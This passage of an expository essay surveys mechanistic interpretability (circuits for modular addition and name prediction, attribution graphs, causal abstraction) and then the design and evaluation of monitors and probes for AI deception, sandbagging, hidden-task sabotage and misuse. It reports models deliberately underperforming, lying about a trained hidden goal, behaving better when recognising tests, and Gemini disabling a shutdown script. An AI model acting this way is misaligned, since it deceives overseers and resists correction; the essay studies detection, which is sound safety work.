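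Such networks first memorise their training examples, and only much later, quite suddenly, start to get new ones right. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could track its five frequencies during training. They found that the rotation method had been forming gradually since about the 1,400th pass through the data, although the network's accuracy had not shown this. The sudden improvement came around the 10,000th pass, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

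### One circle, two algorithms

Finding that a network arranges numbers in circles shows how it represents them, but not whether it adds them by the seemingly obvious method of adding angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was held constant, both trained to add modulo 59. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The standard one appeared to add angles, a method named the Clock algorithm. The other appeared to use a method named Pizza, which starts by finding the midpoint between the two numbers.

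On the 12-hour clock, these pairs all add up to 3:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 225° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 2 | 45° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 5 | 225° | 0.26 |

The midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, at either 45° or 225°. Doubling either angle gives 90° (after removing a full turn from 450°), which is the angle for 3. The network can therefore average its inputs and then double the angle, without having to multiply the inputs.

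But the method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't share. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The closer a midpoint is to the centre, the weaker the score:

$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\dfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The Clock's score is the same without the first factor.

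Zhong and colleagues told the two methods apart this way. In the constant-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, but in the standard network it mostly didn't. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. With only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences, as the Pizza method predicts. The full network is accurate because when one circle can't handle a pair of inputs, another usually can.

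Later work disputes whether these are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the first layer of MLP neurons in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the pairs of inputs formed the same filled disc that midpoints form. After studying 703 trained networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders together can identify a number. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set.

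Zhong and colleagues did measure a clear difference between the two networks' final scores, so the disagreement is partly about how different two computations must be to count as two algorithms. The circles alone didn't settle whether the networks use different algorithms. Even on one of the most thoroughly studied tasks in the field, researchers needed predictions about the scores, and then a closer look at the neurons, to get this far.

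These accounts also left a hole in the middle. Nobody had explained how the MLP block produces its output, only that the output has the right form. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this in for the Pizza networks. They found that the neurons double the angle by approximating an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together add up to roughly

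$\displaystyle\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$

where $k$ is the circle's frequency and $\phi$ is a setting that differs from neuron to neuron. On the left is the angle of the midpoint, and on the right is the angle of the sum.

Yip and colleagues then tested their explanation with a measure of understanding that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. Running an MLP block on every possible input and listing the results explains nothing about the block. If the integral really describes the block, it should be possible to bound the block's error from the weights alone, without running it on every pair. Yip and colleagues found such a bound, and it was tight enough to be informative.

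### The circuit that picks a name

Modular addition is a task with a neat mathematical structure, and the network does nothing else. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attempted the same kind of explanation for a language model, using the name task that has served as an example in several experiments above. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small version of GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues proposed that it does so in three steps:

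1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the output and assigns each step to particular attention heads. "Name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. "S-inhibition" heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, John. Other heads detect that John has appeared before and pass on the name's position. The complete circuit has 26 heads, including some that make the right answer less likely and some that act as backups.

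Wang and colleagues tested whether name mover heads copy any name they attend to, as the label implies, by calculating what three of them would write if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five words the heads promoted most over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers overwrote everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

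Wang and colleagues also tested the algorithm on new sentences. If the model looks for repeated names, mentioning Mary a second time should lead to more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition matters. But the model was still right more than three-quarters of the time after the second mention of Mary. If it discarded every repeated name, it would have had no names left and should have done no better than guessing.

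In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on sentences of this kind. The table shows the average preference for the right name, measured as the gap between the two names' scores.

| Sentence | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
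| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain on the new sentences, where the stated algorithm should fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. To run the circuit alone, researchers overwrite every path outside it. In the original sentences only John appears twice, so the circuit includes a path from John's second mention to the heads that detect repetition, but none from Mary's. In the new sentences, the overwriting therefore stops information about Mary's repetition from reaching those heads, while information about John's still gets through. This unintentionally removes the difficulty from the new sentences, so the circuit gets the right answer.

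A search for new circuits that handle these sentences in the full model found all the original heads again, with a few added connections. The locations carried over to the new sentences better than the algorithm did. A researcher who checked only whether the same heads were involved would have thought the explanation had generalised.

### Tracing one answer through a large model

Finding 26 heads in a small model took a team of researchers a great deal of work. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that automates part of this work and applied it to one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method trains a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from millions of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a single prompt, it then computes how much each active feature contributes to each later one and removes the weak links. The resulting diagram, called an attribution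 graph, shows how the features lead from the prompt to the answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe several such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment supports a claim about the steps as well as the location, because changing the intermediate value from Texas to California led to the answer that the remaining step should produce.

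The graph for 36 + 59 showed two paths. One estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described carrying the one. A similar method might explain why Mueller and colleagues found so little trace of a stored carry, although they tested different models.

Lindsey and colleagues report that they got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. They also acknowledge that the substitute doesn't reproduce the MLP blocks perfectly, so each graph contains error terms, which carry influence that no feature explains. The substitute might also reach the same output as the original by different steps, which is why the experiments on the original model are important.

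The method also doesn't explain why each attention head attends where it does. It takes the attention patterns as given and traces only the information that passes through them. For GPT-2's name task, this would leave out the central step, because the model picks the right name by attending to it. Each graph also describes only one prompt. A graph for Dallas doesn't show whether the model uses the same steps for Toronto, so researchers have to compare many graphs before they can state a general algorithm.

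### Testing an algorithm against a network

Each of these accounts is a claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm, and causal abstraction is a formal test of that claim. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and specify which activations correspond to which variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on the activations has the same result as the matching intervention on the variables.

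*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. In the network, two hidden units handle the first pair. One is 1 if the first input is larger, and the other is 1 if the second is larger, so the two units are equal only when the inputs match. Another two units do the same for the last pair.

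The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the last doesn't, so the algorithm answers "no". In the source input, 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair doesn't match. If the algorithm's first check is given its value from the source, both checks have the value "no match", so they agree and the answer becomes "yes". To run the same experiment on the network, researchers copy the first two hidden units from the source run into the base run. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should also change to "yes", and in this example it does.

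Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which network and algorithm agree:

$\text{IIA} = \dfrac{\text{number of base–source pairs on which the two outputs match}}{\text{number of pairs tested}}$

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching that tests whether the model's answer changes to the one the proposed algorithm would give, whereas ordinary patching tests only whether the answer changes.

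### When every algorithm fits

How much a perfect score shows depends on which mappings researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

Much as a powerful enough probe can do a task itself, a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute the variable itself. If every input produces a different activation, the mapping can work out which input the network received and calculate the variable from that. To map back to the network, it can look for an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the mapping carries out the algorithm and the network only provides the activations it uses.

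Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. With flexible mappings, language models that had random weights and had learned nothing reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on the name task. Allowing only linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions, prevents this. But some networks seem to store some information in non-linear form, which a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

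Even tight restrictions may leave several algorithms that fit a network, as they did for the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied. One of the two algorithms they tried computes whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and the other computes "A without B" and "B without A" separately. The algorithms have different intermediate steps, yet the researchers found a total of 159 mappings with a perfect score across the two.

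Geiger and colleagues give an example of how the choice of variables can create such conflicts. Suppose a rival algorithm for the four-input task computes the final answer in a single step, and also checks whether the first pair matches but never uses the result. The first check affects the answer in the original algorithm but not in the rival. Yet relabelling the variables turns one algorithm into the other exactly. The rival's two variables determine whether the last pair matches, because it matches if and only if the first check agrees with the final answer. Changing only the first check in the original then corresponds to changing both variables in the rival. Whether the first check matters therefore depends on what counts as a single change.

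Geiger and colleagues don't think this makes causal abstraction useless. Philosophers noticed the same problem decades ago: with a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system could count as running almost any program. Most concluded that the mapping needs limits. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to work out which limits is to consider generalization and prediction. A mapping is worth having if it helps predict what the network will do in cases other than those used to construct it.

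This seems to be the right approach, but it's incomplete because a flexible mapping may generalise well to inputs that resemble the old ones. Random networks could help too. Sutter and colleagues found that as a language model trains, simpler mappings become enough for a perfect score. If a simple mapping works on the trained network and only a complicated one works on random copies, training has evidently produced something that the simple mapping picks up. Researchers would then need to report both how complicated their mapping was and how well it scored.

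### From face patches to a face code

In at least one case in neuroscience, localization led to a good account of what the cells in a region compute. In the 2000s, Doris Tsao and colleagues used brain scans to find several small areas in monkeys that respond more to faces than to other objects. When they recorded from single cells in one of these face patches, nearly all the cells that responded to pictures responded more strongly to faces. They now knew where to look, but many different computations could make a cell respond this way.

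Le Chang and Tsao found out much more in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017). They recorded 205 cells while monkeys looked at 2,000 generated faces, each described by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin tone and texture. Each cell's firing rate was roughly a weighted sum of those numbers. In the terms used for language models, each cell had its own direction in the space of faces and fired according to how far along that direction a face lay.

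The leading alternative was that each cell stores a particular face and fires less the more another face differs from it. The two theories predict different responses. Suppose faces are described by only two numbers, and a cell's direction depends only on the first. If the cell measures position along that direction, it should respond equally to the faces (3, 0) and (3, 4), but if it stores the face (3, 0), it should respond less to (3, 4). Chang and Tsao generated faces that looked very different from each other but had the same position along a cell's direction, and the cell responded to them almost identically. They could also use the 205 firing rates to reconstruct a face that closely resembled the one the monkey had seen.

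This description goes well beyond a location, because it specifies an operation, rules out a serious rival and predicts responses to new faces. It doesn't explain how earlier areas compute the weighted sums, or how the monkey uses them to recognise anyone. It may also be too narrow. Vinken and colleagues reported in 2023 that how strongly a cell prefers faces can be predicted from its responses to other objects, which researchers can't discover by showing the cell only faces. The finding suggests that the cells respond to more general visual properties.

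Some psychologists doubt that we can learn anything about how the mind works from knowing where a process happens. Max Coltheart argued in 2006 that no one had yet managed to use brain imaging to decide between competing psychological theories. Mike Page argued more generally that year that most theories of memory or reading don't specify which part of the brain does what, so finding the part can neither support nor refute them.

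The face patches don't really contradict this. Both theories are compatible with the same patches, so the scans didn't favour directions over stored faces. The scans showed Chang and Tsao where to put their electrodes, which saved them from searching a large area for the right cells. Henson's forward inference is a better reply to the sceptics because it uses patterns of activity to test theories, but it too begins with differing theories rather than a map. Researchers can probably use localization in neural networks in much the same two ways, to choose which components to study and to test an algorithm that someone has already proposed.

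### Tests for a mechanistic claim

A mechanistic claim should describe each part precisely enough that someone could compute its output from its input. "These units are involved in arithmetic" doesn't meet this standard, even when the location is useful. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that the more two ways of writing a problem engage the same units in a model, the more likely the model is to generalise from one to the other. But the paper states that its results don't show what those units compute. The best way to check a proposed operation is to substitute it for the part, as Nanda and colleagues did with their formulas.

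The claim should also hold up on inputs that weren't used to find the mechanism, and researchers should report where it fails. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuit scored 83% on the original kind of sentence and between 81% and 88% after most changes, such as adding adjectives or a longer distracting phrase. It failed when an adverb came between the last noun and the verb, which suggests that the final components work only directly after a noun phrase. Comparing a circuit with the full model is also essential. If Nainani and colleagues had looked only at how often the circuit they tested was right, its performance on the new sentences would have seemed a great success.

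Ruling out a rival algorithm requires an experiment for which the algorithms predict different results. Clock and Pizza give the same answers to almost every sum, but they predict different scores for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Where no such experiment exists, as with XOR, both algorithms should be reported. Two different circuits aren't necessarily rivals, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for verb agreement from five models, using different samples of sentences. On average, the circuits kept about 90% or more of their model's accuracy. With zero or mean ablation, they did no better on the kind of sentence they came from than on other kinds. The paper interprets the circuits as different samples of one mechanism.

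Finally, researchers should report how much of the behaviour is left unexplained, which a single score can hide. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the name circuit's score depends heavily on the ablation method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the same 26 heads scored 0.96 with mean ablation and 0.64 with resample ablation, where a score of 1 matches the full model.

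Wang and colleagues had already looked for what their circuit left out. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing heads should affect both equally. It did for heads chosen at random and for whole groups such as the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap between the two equal to 87% of the original preference, so the full model must have had other ways of doing the task. Wang and colleagues also didn't explain what the MLP blocks contribute, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first are removed.

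Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit also fails to reproduce most of GPT-2's mistakes. With mean ablation, the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close calls. Errors are often close calls, which a small disturbance might tip the other way, so closeness could explain part of the gap but not all of it.

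They then searched for the missing parts, counting the same head at two positions in a sentence as two parts. Adding 63 of these parts raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the added heads changed where the name movers attend, causing them to copy the wrong name. The original circuit explained GPT-2's correct answers fairly well but omitted much of what causes its errors.

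## Detecting misconduct: when a reliable signal is enough

Hardly any account of a large language model would meet all these standards, but some purposes don't require it. A smoke alarm only responds to particles in the air, yet a household can rely on it if it usually sounds when there is a fire and rarely when someone burns toast. An AI monitor is a similar detector that runs while a model works and raises an alert. If a direction in some layer reliably separates lies from honest answers, a monitor can use it even if nobody knows how the model produces a lie or whether later layers use that direction.

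The operator of a monitor needs a different kind of evidence, namely how often it misses misconduct and how often it raises a false alarm on data like the traffic it will monitor. Those rates mean little if the test examples are mislabeled. They also have to hold up when the operator switches to a new model, a longer conversation or another kind of task. And the monitor should catch misconduct that a person or another model would miss by reading the text, or at least cost less than having them read it.

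### One deceptive run in 10,000

If misconduct is rare, even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a monitor catches 95% of deceptive runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. In a million runs, 100 are deceptive and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest runs, which is 9,999. The share of alerts that are real is

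$\dfrac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$

This is Poldrack's calculation for Broca's area with different numbers. The monitor's likelihood ratio is 95, compared with 2.3 for the brain area, but with prior odds of 1 to 9,999, the posterior probability is still only about 1%.

Whether 0.9% is good enough depends on what an alert triggers. If every alert stops a run, the operator will interrupt about 105 honest runs for each deceptive one. If an alert only sends the run to a reviewer, the monitor is useful, because a reviewer who reads about 1% of the runs will see 95% of the deceptive ones. But at ten minutes each, the 10,094 reviews would take about 1,680 hours.

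The table shows how the million runs turn out with a lower false-alarm rate or a second check. The second check catches 90% of the deceptive runs that reach it. It confirms 1% of the false alarms if its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, but might confirm 20% if the same things cause errors in both.

| Monitor | Deceptive runs caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
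| 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1%, then an unrelated check | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| 1%, then a check with similar weaknesses | 86 | 2,000 | 4.1% |

Adding an unrelated second check helps almost as much as cutting false alarms a hundredfold, though it means missing about nine cases. It also reduces reviewing time to about 31 hours. In practice, the usual way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold, which also means catching fewer deceptive runs.

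It also matters what the 1% is a percentage of. An agent may take 50 steps in a run. If a monitor checks every step, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, then $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%, of honest runs will set it off at least once. (This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If they cluster in a few runs, the figure will be lower.)

### Probes for deception

In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried one of the simplest possible monitors. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained a probe to tell the honest character from the dishonest one. Such examples take almost no effort to make. They hoped the probe would also respond to deception that nobody asked for, and earlier work had found that probes of this type carry over to new settings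 surprisingly well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a similar method.

In the auditing game, a team had to work out which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. On a sandbagging model called Cedar, the probes' deception scores were clearly higher across many tests, although some unrelated behaviours also raised them. The same probing method failed on another sandbagging model, Oak. Its scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had received the password that made it stop, and nobody could make sense of the pattern.

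Other researchers had found that probes in this style did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is partly why Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on a wider range of models. They also questioned the tests themselves, because when a probe doesn't respond to a supposed lie, the probe may be at fault or the model may not have been lying.

### What counts as a lie?

Deception is harder to confirm after the fact than a fire. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they would need to test a detector properly. The dangerous case is strategic deception, in which a system acts in order to create a false belief. A bluffing poker player does this, but a stick insect doesn't, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that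 whining opens the door. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog. To find out, researchers would have to change what the user believes and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Role-play is a more common problem, because the easiest way to make a model deceive someone is to put it in a story. In one popular test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of whoever wrote such a prompt, it often said AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues have similar doubts about an insider-trading test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, acts on a tip, and then has to explain the trade to its boss. The model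 may be trying to mislead someone, or it may only be playing Alpha.

A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues think its belief about itself had really changed, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

Wrong labels can make a bad detector look excellent. If 95 of 100 "deceptive" test examples were really role-play, a probe that detected only role-play would seem to catch 95% of deception.

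Every way around this has drawbacks. Researchers can take labels from the model's written reasoning, but a probe tested on them may detect only deception that the model writes down, which a text monitor could catch anyway. They can fine-tune a model to keep a secret, but, as Cooney and colleagues also warn, the model may not hold the belief it is supposed to be lying about. Or they can look more broadly for statements that the model treats as false, whatever its motive. These will include some harmless fiction, but strategic deception usually involves saying something false at some point, and an investigator can ask follow-up questions.

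### A larger test with sabotage

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, chose the broader category. They assembled 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether the last reply contains a falsehood that the model should recognise as one. In most cases, the transcript alone is enough to determine the label. For example, after an honest or dishonest answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply is "Yes" or "No".

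A check by another language model estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, which is low for a dataset of this size. But if 0.74% of the "honest" examples in a test set contained lies, a perfect detector would appear to raise false alarms on 0.74% of them, so the set couldn't be used to confirm the 0.01% false-alarm rate in the table above.

The team trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, and used them to monitor agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it was also told to carry out a hidden one. After every tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", to which "No" is a lie once the agent has begun the hidden task. They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores for the two.

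The best probes scored 0.987 on one collection of these tasks, and the best text monitor scored 0.977, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. These scores average over all possible thresholds, including ones that flag half of all honest steps and would be useless in practice. The difference was much larger when Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of honest steps. With one agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the hidden task began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

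These results are impressive, but they don't show that probes beat the best available text monitors. The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their written reasoning, and commercial providers blocked many requests to the strongest models. The researchers also set each threshold using the same runs they tested the detector on, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on new runs. The agents had been told to carry out the hidden task, so it's uncertain how well the probes would detect an agent that chose to do so.

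Results were more stable on large models than on small ones. On the smallest Qwen model, changing the inserted question moved a probe's score by up to 0.33, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. The type of probe mattered on Kimi K3, where an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89 and the two probes that read many tokens scored 0.98.

Some lies are impossible to detect from the transcript alone. Two models may use identical words to deny having a secret goal that only one of them has. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective here, but the new ones did well on most of the same models. They scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. A simpler method did just as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and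 denying the lie. This method had a median score of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe, so the probe added little on this test.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had themselves trained one of the eight models to recommend a fictional company called Bird Labs to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally for users on the free tier. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2% when the prompt identified a free user. The weights were the same in both cases, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found nothing.

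This may not have been a mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, "believes" that it has no hidden goal. The probe may have read that belief correctly, while the auditor wanted to know how the model behaved towards everyone else.

### Monitors on live traffic

Harmful requests from customers are easier to monitor than deception by the model. An expert can usually read a request and judge whether it asks for help with an attack, so the labels are more trustworthy. Companies have also gone further with these monitors. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations they use. Running a second model of similar size on all the same text could double the cost of the service.

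Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested many designs on kinds of data not used in training, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens. The table compares three of the probes they tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the prompts and classified them.

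| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe using only its highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| The probe they chose | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

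The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all tokens, so harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. Suppose that 100 harmful tokens score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the average is above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will almost certainly score high. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, which largely avoids both errors.

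The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Flash. But it raised false alarms on 6.7% of legitimate security questions, which closely resemble attacks, compared with 14.1% for Flash. No detector was best on every kind of data, so an operator needs the error rates for each kind and an idea of how much of each to expect.

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would also produce more false alarms than reviewers could check if attacks were as rare as the deceptive runs in the earlier example. Kramár and colleagues reduced errors by using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash. When Flash handled 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

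Anthropic takes a similar approach to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe checks every exchange as the model writes. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alert. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language model trained for the purpose. The probe and the language model seem to pick up different signs of harm, as a useful second check requires.

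In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while an earlier system flagged 0.38%. It used less than a fortieth of the computation needed by a single language model that checks everything, and about an eighth of that needed by a two-stage system without probes. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it, and none found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

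The 0.05% includes any correct alerts, so the false-alarm rate can't be noticeably higher. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and the assumptions from the earlier example, 16% of a monitor's alerts would be correct. Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure how common real attacks are, so the actual share of correct alerts could be quite different.

Monitoring agents is harder because their runs are long and the harm may appear only partway through. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that scores each token as the model works, so an operator could stop the run early. The training data combined synthetic attacks with records from deployment. According to the paper, accuracy is one obstacle to the wide use of such probes, since defending a computer system is often very hard to distinguish from attacking it.

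### Two laboratories change course

Two leading interpretability teams now put practical results of this sort ahead of complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) instead recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and keeping whatever works best.

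One example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, without needing to know how the model recognises a test, and the rate rose to about 8%.

Researchers can sometimes investigate misconduct without looking inside the model. DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

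The team had also expected probes built from the interpretable features of sparse autoencoders to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. This is evidence against the idea that a detector becomes more reliable when people can understand its parts, at least when that understanding comes from a list of named features.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns about the opposite mistake. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions will "ace your benchmark while failing on actual strategic deception". Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will prove useful. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue it, but thinks too many already prefer it.

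Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitors that read text may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

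Anthropic already runs monitors that draw on internal activity, some of which use tools that translate it into text. But Lindsey says these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are better used as one of several checks.

### Knowing when the signal will fail

A critic can reply that a signal nobody understands may stop working without warning. The deception probes worked on Cedar but failed on Oak, and the Bird Labs probe worked for one type of customer but not another. Researchers might have predicted these failures if they had known how each model produced its false answers. A signal can also stop tracking misconduct if someone trains or prompts the model against it.

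Defenders answer that failure rates can be measured, as they are for smoke alarms and medical tests whose workings most users don't understand. This is a good answer for false alarms, because an operator who reviews every alert soon learns how many are wrong and can raise the threshold if there are too many.

Human review works less well for finding misses. In the earlier example, the monitor misses 5 deceptive runs in a million, and these are among the 989,906 runs it didn't flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. So researchers have to plant misconduct and count how much of it the monitor catches. If it catches all of 300 planted cases, they can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of cases like the planted ones. Experts can write realistic examples of harmful requests, but Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone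 can yet do the same for strategic deception.

Some understanding helps in choosing what to plant, but a full account of the model isn't necessary. The failure on long prompts follows from how the linear probe averages its scores, so researchers could have predicted it without knowing how Gemini recognises an attack. Engineers test smoke alarms on both smouldering and flaming fires because they know the two produce different smoke. Nobody has a comparable list of the kinds of deception to test. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite evidence that models represent different kinds of deception differently, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". Until researchers have such a list, a low miss rate on one kind of deception is weak evidence about the others.

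## Explaining, predicting and ruling out: safety conclusions that need more

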